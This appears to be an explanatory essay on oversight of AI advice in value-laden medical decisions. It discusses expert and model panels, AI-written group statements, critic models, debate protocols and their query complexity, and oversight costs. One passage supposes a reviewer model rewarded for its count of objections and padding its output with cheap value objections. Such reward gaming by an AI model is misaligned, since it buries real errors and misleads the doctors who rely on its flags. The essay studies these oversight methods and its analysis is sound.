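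| Panel | Minority judges who were right and gave in | Minority judges who were wrong and corrected themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, discussion was more likely to make a lone dissenting judge abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Low confidence doesn't explain this, because in uniform panels of three the correct minority was slightly more confident than the mistaken minority. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, though the result is statistically convincing only for panels of seven, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The diverse panels varied both the models and the profiles, so it is unclear which helped.

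Requiring consensus made minority judges conform more often. In uniform panels of three, they changed their answers in 25% of discussions that could end in disagreement and in 54% of those that had to end in consensus. Majority judges changed theirs in 8% and 5%, respectively. Requiring consensus also lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Nobody can say whether A, the minority on the woman's operation, is right. The pressure to conform still matters, because if A gave in after being outnumbered by B and C, the hospital would record a unanimous panel and the family would never learn that an expert had favoured surgery.

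### Juries of models

A hospital could convene a jury of AI models in seconds, at a small fraction of the cost of experts' time. But models tend to make the same mistakes. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small open models on 64,824 judgements of whether answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from the top five models was right 89.61% of the time. Voting hardly improved accuracy because the strongest models shared most of their errors.

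These judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare it with a student's. Laddha and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to subjective evaluation or to specialised fields such as medicine and law. They also told the models to be strict, lenient or especially concerned with safety. Accuracy on quick verdicts changed by 0.08 percentage points for one of the strongest models and by about 10 points for a weaker one. If such instructions have equally little effect on strong models' answers to value questions, a hospital won't get a varied jury just by giving copies of one model different roles.

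A jury can do better when its members are searching for something. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to find faulty steps in solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. Three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, pooled their findings and beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which outperformed a single copy. The jury also cost 8% to 16% as much as Opus. Pooling mostly helped by catching faults that a single judge had overlooked. Jurors can check a false step in a proof once one of them has found it, but they can't check a value judgement in the same way, such as the claim that a year in full-time care is worth 0.8 of a year of living independently.

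Models that stand in for human experts may also overstate how much those experts agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, starting each AI agent from one participant's original answer. After unblinding the data, Shao ran two more analyses to make the comparison fairer. In these, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. The AI groups' agreement didn't track accuracy. If the same happens with moral questions, a simulated ethics committee would make the profession look more united than it is.

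### Votes, Delphi rounds and jury learning

The simplest way to run a panel is to collect each expert's vote before anyone speaks. This keeps one expert's mistake from spreading to the others and preserves any disagreement. But the experts can't learn from each other. If only B knows that most people die soon after becoming fully dependent, A and C will vote without knowing it.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, is designed to let experts share information while limiting social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. An organiser sends them a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and they answer again. The rounds usually continue until the answers stop changing. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate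 answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two.

Those studies scored forecasts and other judgements with known answers. In a dispute about values, answers that move towards the middle could mean that the experts have learned something, or that the outliers are tired of explaining their answers. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest that groups share their reasons as well as their judgements, and control who hears whose opinion and when. To apply this, a hospital could run several Delphi rounds on the forecast, tell the experts the result, and then ask each of them once, privately, for *w*, the worth of a year in care, and *b*, the burden of the operation. It should also ask whether they would operate, because the panel's separate answers can imply a different decision from the one most of its members would vote for.

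Jury learning makes the choice of panel explicit in an AI system. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for tasks on which people disagree, such as detecting toxic comments. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would judge a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws matching annotators and reports the predicted verdict and dissent. When content moderators tried it, the juries they chose changed 14% of the classifications.

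The same approach could show a hospital how its advice would change if nurses or disabled people made up half the panel. But the system only predicts what particular people would say, and its predictions could fail in unusual cases. The hospital would also still have to decide who belongs on the panel.

### Group statements written by AI

An AI system can also help a group write down what it agrees on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people in Britain. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people would reach agreement if they could reason together under ideal conditions.

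Participants, usually in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system held a simulated election and showed the group the winners. Members ranked these, criticised the top one, and then ranked a set of revised statements.

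People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had training and a financial incentive but weren't professionals. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight points on a scale where an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 100. In a group of five, that equals one person changing sides in every five discussions. Agreement didn't rise when people only read each other's opinions.

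Minorities kept some influence over the text. They made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had an estimated weight, based on the wording, of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

This could be useful for a divided medical panel, depending on what the statement contains. A, B and C might all endorse "her quality of life should guide the decision", which would give the family no information, or they might endorse a statement that they accept the forecast but disagree about life in care and the burden of surgery. Tessler and colleagues observe that people may support a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. But their system selects for approval, which both statements might win. Critics in Communications of the ACM add that friction and emotion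 help people understand each other's values, and that people lose this when they deal with a machine instead of one another.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that the system's voting rule also lets a slight majority override everyone else. If the system drafts 99 neutral statements that everybody considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority, the insulting statement wins if a bare majority prefers it. Minorities had influence on average in the 2024 experiments, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

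One proposed rule gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. This protects minorities when a group is choosing among many wordings, though someone has to decide which statements count as possible. It wouldn't help A if the panel had only two equally weighted options, "operate" and "do not operate", because only more than half the panel could then block either.

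Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI facilitation on a choice that depends heavily on values. In two studies with 879 people, groups of three chatted for five minutes about how to divide real money among charities. An AI facilitator took part, except in some of the second study's discussions. Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, but it shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points.

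Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone, but measures of who actually spoke showed no improvement. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on its experts' satisfaction to tell whether an AI facilitator had treated them fairly or steered them.

### What a panel's verdict is worth

A panel can alert a family to a disagreement that a single doctor would not have mentioned, but a small panel often misses it. If the profession is split 60 to 40, three randomly chosen experts will all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree 9% of the time. A three-to-two vote shows that experts disagree, but the share of the profession that favours surgery could still plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The adviser should report the vote count and the size of the panel, and use a larger survey if it wants to describe the profession.

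Panels can also make a decision easier to accept, particularly when it sets a rule for many people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys. Critics had questioned whether the old rules were fair to older patients and gave enough weight to medical urgency. After rounds of public consultation that included patients, officials adopted a formula with ten variables, which both doctors and patient groups praised. The process took 20 years. No experiment could show that the ten weights are correct, but the people affected had a chance to object to them.

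The three experts in the woman's case lack that kind of authority. Their two-to-one vote against surgery doesn't make their average view of full-time care more accurate than A's. Neither the woman nor anyone who lives in such care took part. The hospital could add care home residents to the panel, but the residents would describe what that life is worth to them, and the woman might have judged it differently.

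## What can an adversarial reviewer achieve?

An adversarial reviewer only has to find a flaw in the advice, and can sometimes do so without knowing what the right advice would be. For example, a reviewer with no opinion on whether the 82-year-old woman should have surgery can still notice that the adviser's survival figures come from much younger patients. A panel has to reach a verdict, which is hard to defend when its members disagree about what makes life worth living.

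### Critics, devil's advocates and red teams

The simplest reviewer is a critic model, an AI system that reads one answer and reports any faults it finds. It may also be allowed to report that the answer is correct.

A devil's advocate is someone a group asks to argue against the plan it favours. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished it in 1983. In dialectical inquiry, a related technique, that person also has to propose an alternative.

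A red team tries to defeat a plan as an opponent would. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Afghanistan aimed at a supposed suicide bomber killed 10 civilians, including children. The Defense Department's review concluded that a red team might have prevented it, according to *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*. The military had misidentified the target, and a red team could have challenged the identification without settling how many civilian deaths a strike can justify.

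In an adversarial collaboration, people who hold opposing views, rather than being assigned them, design and carry out research together. Each side can object to the other's tests before seeing any results.

### One objection, then a check

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of training rewards in May 2026. They had one AI model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its solution. A copy of the model acted as the critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

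Elasky and colleagues scored judges on how well they identified both correct and wrong solutions. In the three model pairings where the critic helped, it raised this score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later rebuttals, the judges in these pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The researchers don't extend this finding to training, where later rebuttals might still be useful.

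*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case in which the critic changed the judge's verdict. A program had to build a branching network whose branch sizes added up to a given total, or report that this was impossible. For a network of three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program treated 3 as possible. The judge had tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic then pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program would fail. The judge worked through that input and rejected the program.

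In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero that the program didn't have, and confidently dismissed the objection.

The critic made no clear difference in two of the five pairings. In both, it was only about as good as the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had the critic's input. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts that involved its own checking fell from 82% to 31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test for both problems on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on a critic.

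### A better critic by whose standard?

Testing whether a critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge requires an answer key. Programming problems have one, but for the woman's operation, the hospital would have to use one expert's values as the key.

Suppose an adviser recommends surgery for 20 patients like her. A critic that shares expert C's view of full-time care objects every time, while a judge who shares expert A's view approves every time. If the hospital grades them against C's answers, the critic is right in all 20 cases and the judge in none. Grading against A's answers would reverse the scores, so the hospital would learn only whose values the critic shares.

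In the three pairings where a critic helped, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic, so they had in effect adopted its better judgement. A critic is meant to have this effect when the question is whether a program works. But a judge who relied on C's critic in the same way would adopt C's values, and no test with a known answer could show whether that was an improvement.

The condition has a clear meaning for narrower tasks. A hospital could plant wrong survival figures in some recommendations and see whether the critic finds more of them than the judge does. It could also remove the sentence that states a recommendation's value premise and test whether the critic notices.

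### Looking for the crux together

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared debate with collaboration by giving pairs of models expert-level multiple-choice questions. They kept 620 questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model defended its first answer. When collaborating, the models had up to five rounds to look for the crux of their disagreement, and in each round a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. Two weaker models served as judges.

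| What the judge received | Judge right |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. The average advantage was 21.3 points for one pair of models and 4.3 for the other. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration for the second pair. A judge who always trusted the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, though a judge without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was.

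The collaborating models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge nearly always accepted their answer. One judge adopted 605 of 607 agreed answers, so most of its mistakes came from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both models settle on a wrong answer.

Every question in this study had a correct answer, so agreement was at least sometimes progress towards it. If two models started with A's and C's views of full-time care and one gave way, the judge would probably accept the result, and the woman's family would never hear about the disagreement. It would be more useful to tell them that the decision depends on *w*, the worth of a year in full-time care, and *b*, the burden of the operation. But only 12 of the discussions ended with the models still disagreeing, so the study provides little evidence about how well they can identify a crux that they can't resolve.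 A hospital that used this method would have to count a clearly stated disagreement as a success.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate affects people in the same way as someone who really disagrees. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. Each participant favoured a low sum. The researchers scripted all the other members' messages, and in some groups one of these members argued for a high sum. The arguments were identical whether participants believed that this was the member's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate.

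Participants who faced a sincere dissenter then considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held. This is especially relevant to disagreements about values, because evidence cannot settle how much someone's pain should count.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, whose own view was unknown, opposed to the assigned position or the same as it. Participants discussed a management problem and then listed possible solutions. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three advocates. This was true even when participants knew that the advocate believed the argument, although the words were the same. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part, since they can't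 persuade that person to change position.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) also found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. The experiment, with 201 employees and managers, compared groups of three who agreed at the start with groups who didn't.

But an assigned critic can be better than none. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in earlier research both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improved groups' performance compared with relying on expert advice without conflict. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found that groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions for a complex plan than groups that used dialectical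 inquiry, but took longer. Real and assigned dissent may also work well together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course of action when their members disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

If these results carry over to the woman's case, the hospital should let A write a dissent in A's own name rather than ask A to "play devil's advocate" against B and C. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that the request alone could make the others take A's real opinion less seriously.

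None of these experiments tested an AI critic. A model instructed to attack every answer is much like a devil's advocate, and doctors might dismiss it for the same reason. The critics in the programming study could also agree with a solution, so their objections carried some information. A hospital could at least let its reviewer approve advice as well, and publish how often the reviewer does so.

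### What opponents settle when they work together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed adversarial collaboration as an alternative to hostile exchanges in journals, but he did not expect it to change many minds. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he joked that people seem to gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain an unwelcome result. He recalled a dispute about attention with his wife, Anne Treisman. They agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, but when those results arrived, whoever had lost quickly found a reason why they proved nothing.

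Kahneman, known for studying the failures of expert intuition, later spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying how good it can be. They agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition, but Klein still admired experts and Kahneman was still critical of them. Klein laughed at stupid mistakes caused by bureaucratic rules, and Kahneman at smug experts who got things wrong. In Charles Stevenson's terms, they had resolved much of their disagreement in belief but still disagreed in attitude.

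Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. No one said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own. The most common outcome was a better understanding of when each side's theory applies. Almost all the researchers would do it again. However, everyone in the sample had finished or nearly finished a project, so people with worse experiences are probably missing.

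Even a purely factual disagreement can persist through a long collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work by 22 people who disagreed about the chance of AI causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The median forecast among the worried participants fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

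The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of the remaining disagreement came from general assumptions, such as whether the world usually changes slowly. So if A and C still disagree after months of discussion, the hospital can't conclude from that alone that they disagree about values.

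According to Mayo's *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, four supporters of the method argue that it can also inform important social and political issues. In the woman's case, A and C could study together how people who enter full-time care after an operation rate their own lives. Before seeing the results, each would write down which findings would change their value for *w*. If C wrote that none would, the hospital would have good evidence that C's objection was about values.

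A and C might still choose a test that doesn't address their disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that tests on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only peripheral parts of those theories. A and C could easily agree to measure residents' moods even though C's real objection is to dependence itself.

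### What a reviewer could find in the woman's case

If the adviser has recommended the major operation, a reviewer could find at least four kinds of fault in the recommendation without deciding what a year in full-time care is worth.

An adversarial reviewer can catch a wrong forecast. The adviser expected 60% of patients like the woman to survive a year after surgery. Suppose the reviewer discovers that this figure comes from patients in their sixties, and that only 30% of patients over 80 survive the year, with half of those survivors in full-time care. On the earlier scale, surgery now scores 0.17 for A, −0.02 for B and 0.02 for C. All three are below the 0.20 for not operating, so the correction alone makes the experts agree that not operating is better.

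Suppose instead that the forecast is right but the adviser overlooked a smaller operation. It gives the woman the same 30% chance of an independent year and a 10% chance of a year in care, with half the burden.

| Expert | No surgery | Smaller operation | Major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

All three experts prefer the smaller operation to no surgery, and B and C rank it first. A would still choose the major operation, but much less now depends on the dispute about full-time care. Nemeth found that sincere dissent leads people to think of more solutions, which is encouraging here because an extra option can help even when nobody's values change.

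The reviewer can expose a hidden value premise. The adviser may have called the operation "medically indicated" without mentioning *w*, although surgery is better only if *w* is above 0, or above one third if the operation is as burdensome as B thinks.

A reviewer can catch an adviser applying a premise unevenly. Suppose the adviser recommended surgery for the woman but advised against it for a man with the same forecast, the same burden of 0.1 and equally unknown wishes. Its advice for the woman requires a *w* above 0, while its advice for the man requires a *w* of 0 or less. The reviewer can see that these are inconsistent without knowing the right value of *w*. A critic model could search thousands of past recommendations for pairs like this, which no doctor has time to do.

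### An objection to every recommendation

Suppose the adviser corrects all these faults and still has to recommend something. If it recommends the major operation, the reviewer can object on C's behalf that a year in full-time care may be worse than death. If it recommends no surgery, the reviewer can object on A's behalf that this gives up a life worth living. Both objections are valid, in that each conclusion follows from a premise that an informed person accepts.

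An objection is evidence of a mistake only if it is more likely to appear when there is a mistake. A reviewer can find a value objection to anything the adviser recommends, so finding one is not evidence about the quality of the advice.

In a large set of recommendations, these objections can bury the useful ones. Imagine a reviewer that reads 100 recommendations. Ten contain factual errors, 40 others rest on contested values, and the remaining 50 have neither problem. The reviewer catches 8 of the 10 errors, objects to all 40 contested recommendations and raises no other flags. That makes 48 flags, and the share that mark an error is

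8 / (8 + 40) = 1/6.

If the hospital treated every flag as an error, it would change 40 recommendations that contained no factual mistake. If its doctors instead learned that five in six flags do not mark errors, they might start to skim the flags and miss some of the eight that do. The reviewer also missed two errors, which are among the 52 recommendations it did not flag.

A reviewer rewarded for the number of valid objections would make this worse, because value objections are easy to produce and nobody can refute them. The hospital could tell the reviewer to raise a value objection only when the adviser hasn't stated the value premise behind its recommendation. If the adviser had already done so in 25 of the 40 contested recommendations, flags would fall from 48 to 23, and each remaining flag would identify something the adviser could fix.

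### Labels and who gets to assign them

The hospital could also require the reviewer to label each objection as factual or value-based. With perfect labels, the 48 flags would split into 8 factual objections, all of which mark errors, and 40 value objections. A relevant expert could check the factual objections. The value objections would go to whoever has the authority to decide, such as the patient or her family.

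Labelling mistakes would quickly reduce this benefit. If the reviewer labelled 10 of the 40 value objections as factual, there would be 18 factual flags, and only 44% of them would mark errors. The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. If the reviewer labelled an objection to a wrong survival figure as a value objection, the family might have to treat the figure as a question of values when somebody should have corrected it.

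Earlier evidence suggests that labels like these will often be disputed. When Borgohain and Mariathas had language models label health criteria, the models differed in how many they labelled value-laden. The physicians who labelled Chandak and colleagues' cases often disagreed about whether an ethical principle was involved at all.

Many objections also belong under both labels. "People in full-time care are miserable" sounds factual, and a survey could test it. If the survey found that most residents are content, C might reply that they have merely lowered their expectations, and that such contentment shouldn't count for much. That reply combines a factual claim about residents' expectations with a value judgment about how much their contentment should count. Similarly, "The forecast is too optimistic" may mean that the figure is wrong, or that doctors should lean towards caution when they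 don't know.

A reviewer can split a mixed objection into separate claims and label each one as factual or about values. For each claim, the hospital can ask the person who made it what finding would make them withdraw it. If they name one, the claim is at least partly factual, though Kahneman's experience suggests that people don't always withdraw a claim when the results they named arrive. If no finding would change their mind, the claim is probably about values. The dispute about AI risk shows the need for a third label, for factual claims that nobody can settle before the decision has to be made.

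People will also have reasons to argue for the label that suits them. If doctors rule on factual objections and the family rules on value objections, a surgeon who wants to operate gains authority by calling the benefit of surgery a medical fact. A relative who dislikes the forecast can call it a matter of opinion. When they can't agree on a label, the hospital should record both versions and check whatever evidence exists, rather than leave the choice to the adviser whose recommendation is under review.

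## What does this oversight cost?

Recording both versions of a disputed objection and checking the evidence take time that doctors could spend on patients. Oversight mainly uses experts' time and computing, delays advice, and leaves some people without advice because the system abstains or because developers have weakened the system to make it easier to check. In theory, debate needs very little of a judge's time. But the theory assumes a single judge whose answers are correct, and contested cases take so much of experts' time largely because one judge isn't enough.

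### How little a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by Debate Query Complexity (DQC), the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must inspect in the question and the debate to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

Suppose that answering a question takes a million simple logical steps, each combining two earlier values. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other either accepts the computation or points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so a perfect opponent always has something to point to. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes about 20 bits because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Three more bits give the claimed result and the two values behind it. For a computation of *s* steps,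 known as a circuit of size *s*, this method shows that

DQC ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, there is also a lower limit of log₂ *n* on the number of bits the judge must read. This is because the judge must be able to end up reading any of the input bits, and a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach only about a million different positions. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this limit by at most three bits.

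Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the result with an input of a million bits, which needs about 20 queries, ignoring constants. If the computation took a trillion steps, the formula would allow up to 43 queries. In both cases, most of the queried bits only give the location of the alleged mistake, and the judge makes a single check.

The saving in human time comes from making the machines do more work. The first debater has to write out a million results, and both debaters have unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol doesn't require the opponent to know where the mistake is, but it needs people to answer many more questions. If an argument has five levels and a sensitivity ρ of 4, one debate guarantees only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. Reaching a 95% chance could take about 3,070 debates, each ending with a question for a person. At 20 minutes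 a question, that is more than 1,000 hours.

Checking everything would take far more work. If each claim had 99 parts, the five levels would end in about 9.5 billion leaf questions. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human's share to one question, but the debaters would then have to work through the whole tree.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the number of queries. In the case of the 82-year-old woman, the disputed step is easy to read, but the hospital has to pay several people to judge it, and they will still disagree.

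### What disagreement adds

If 12 leaf questions remain in a case and an expert needs 20 minutes for each, one expert spends four hours on the case, and a panel of five spends 20 hours in total.

Even then, the panel gives only a rough idea of how the profession divides. The number of randomly chosen respondents needed to estimate a percentage with 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²,

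where *p* is the share who give one answer and *e* is the margin of error. For an even split and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is about 384. At 20 minutes each, those respondents would spend 128 hours on a single question. These are illustrative calculations, and they assume that everyone replies.

The survey needs more respondents when doctors disagree. If 90% of doctors gave the same answer, about 138 respondents would be enough for the same margin of error. Halving that margin would quadruple the number needed.

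A hospital can reuse a survey, however. If it does so for 1,000 similar patients, the 128 hours come to less than eight minutes each, while a new panel would take 20 hours every time. But the survey would measure how doctors in general weigh a year in full-time care, and this woman might weigh it very differently.

### What experts' time costs in practice

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. At median US wages, one review cost $86. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts. But if an expert reviewed each attempt and redid the task whenever GPT-5's version wasn't better than an expert's, the work went only 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

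Newer models fail less often, but review still limits how much they can speed up the process. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that even an AI system that worked instantly could make the process at most about 3.7 times as fast, unless review also became quicker.

These figures assume one reviewer who makes no mistakes. Four reviewers would spend 436 minutes in total, more than one expert needs to do the whole task. A hospital may still want four opinions on a contested operation, but it can't expect them to save expert time. The calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and preventing that harm may be the best reason for review.

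Hospital ethics services already handle cases much like the woman's. Nowak, Schildmann and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology*, describe 24 requests for help at a German hospital. The patients' median age was 79, and 20 of them could not make their own decisions. In 18 cases, the staff were unsure how to balance benefit against harm. A first session usually took 20 to 45 minutes and included one to three ethics consultants as well as doctors and nurses. Some cases needed up to four meetings.

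Other services take longer. *Types of Ethical Problems and Expertise in Clinical Ethics Consultation in Psychiatry* reports on four observed consultations, which lasted 1.25 to 2.5 hours. A 90-minute meeting of six people uses nine hours of staff time, so 20 hours for a difficult case is high but not absurd.

Few hospitals could often spend 20 hours on a case. According to *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, a national survey, hospitals with at least 500 beds spent an average of 104 staff hours a week on their ethics programmes, while those with fewer than 100 beds spent 5.6. A 20-hour case would take about a fifth of a large hospital's weekly hours and more than three weeks' worth of a small hospital's.

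Monetary estimates are less reliable. *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies* puts approval of a simple research project in Hanover at roughly €400 to €840, but that figure relies on an estimate of the committee's hours generated by Google's Gemini model. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of research on outcomes, lists one estimate that running a consultation practice costs about $150,000 a year.

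A hospital may recover some of that money. One study reviewed in *Clinical ethics consultations* found that a hospital had avoided $288,827 in costs over six months, partly through shorter stays and fewer procedures. What the hospital spent is unclear, because the review gives $12,000 as the cost per patient in one place and as the hospital's expenses for the ethicist and supporting resources in another. The four studies that looked at costs also had conflicting results. Savings are a risky measure of success, because a hospital that judged its ethics service by them would reward advice against treatment and so favour C's view over A's.

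### Computing is the cheap part

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a typical debate run with a small model cost about a third of a cent. It used seven calls to the model and about 14,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of input. The $86 spent on one expert review would pay for about 27,000 of these debates. Debates between the most capable models cost far more, but even at a thousand times the small model's price, a debate would be much cheaper than an expert review.

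Debate can still be a poor use of computing. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small models on questions with known answers. Their version of debate has no judge; models read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. This took 3.4 times as many tokens and 1.6 times as long as a simple vote among nine independent answers, mainly because the models kept rereading the discussion. Debate averaged 84.4% accuracy and the simple vote 84.8%.

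*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) similarly found that small identical models did at least as well when each corrected its own work alone. Token use can also be unpredictable. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), adversarial debate used the most tokens on average of the methods compared, with only a middling success rate, and some debate-style runs reached about 70,000 tokens.

Debate before a judge has a better record, but the money might still be better spent elsewhere. When Elasky and colleagues used a second consultant instead of a critic, it made no clear difference in one pairing of models and made the judge worse in another. Using a larger judge worked much better. It cut debate's advantage on programming problems from 14 points to about 3, because the larger judge could find most of the mistakes unaided. A larger judge would not help in this way with the woman's operation,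 because it would still have to get its value for a year in care from somewhere.

Shorter reasoning also saves computing. Laddha and colleagues tested small judges that could give a verdict in ten tokens or reason for up to 8,192. Short verdicts were often just as good for checking mathematics, but they lowered one model's accuracy on a common-sense test from about 95% to 71%.

Debate also slows training. Kenton and colleagues used about half of each batch to train the critic and cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Their model therefore took longer to reach its peak accuracy.

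### Cheaper substitutes for experts

Experts are the expensive part of this oversight, so developers have good reason to replace them with models that predict their judgements. *GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. However, *GDPval* doesn't treat the grader as a full substitute for experts.

Agreement is a misleading score when opinion is split. If doctors are split 60 to 40 against surgery for patients like the woman, two of them picked at random will agree 52% of the time. A model that always predicts "do not operate" will agree with a random doctor 60% of the time. The model therefore scores higher than a doctor would, even though it never gives the answer that 40% of doctors favor. It would be fairer to test how well the model predicts the split. Someone would have to survey doctors to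 check the prediction, but the hospital could then use the model on many cases.

Spot checks are another way to reduce the cost of oversight. They work well for common factual errors but can easily miss rare disputes about values. If 100 of an adviser's 10,000 answers are contested, a random check of 200 answers will include two of them on average, and none about 13% of the time. The result also depends on who checks the answers. If the adviser always follows A's values, A will find nothing wrong with the contested answers, while C may reject many of them.

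The most promising way to save time is to keep full review for contested cases. At 20 hours each, reviewing 100 cases would take 2,000 hours, compared with 200,000 for all 10,000. To identify those 100, a hospital could ask two doctors for a quick opinion on each case and convene a panel only if they disagree. But if doctors split 60 to 40 on the contested cases, the two would agree on just over half of them, and those would never reach the panel.

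AI researchers often let a model do this sorting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) and *iMAD* (2025) both describe systems that save tokens by debating only selected questions. The first selects questions on which the model is uncertain. Selecting by uncertainty makes sense if models tend to be unsure when they are wrong, but the models Chandak and colleagues tested were about as decisive on cases that split physicians as on the rest. A hospital that relied on a model's confidence might therefore skip review in the cases that most needed it.

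### When waiting decides the case

In the German hospital, the ethics team nearly always held its first meeting within a day of the request. It usually reached a recommendation in about a day, and never took more than seven days. Kusterbeck describes a US service that holds most of its meetings within two days and rarely needs one within hours. This is quick for a committee, but Nowak and colleagues report that two of the 24 patients died before the first meeting.

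Recognising a problem took much longer than discussing it. The median request came 12.5 days after the patient entered hospital. An AI adviser that flagged a contested choice on the first day might save more time than a faster panel would.

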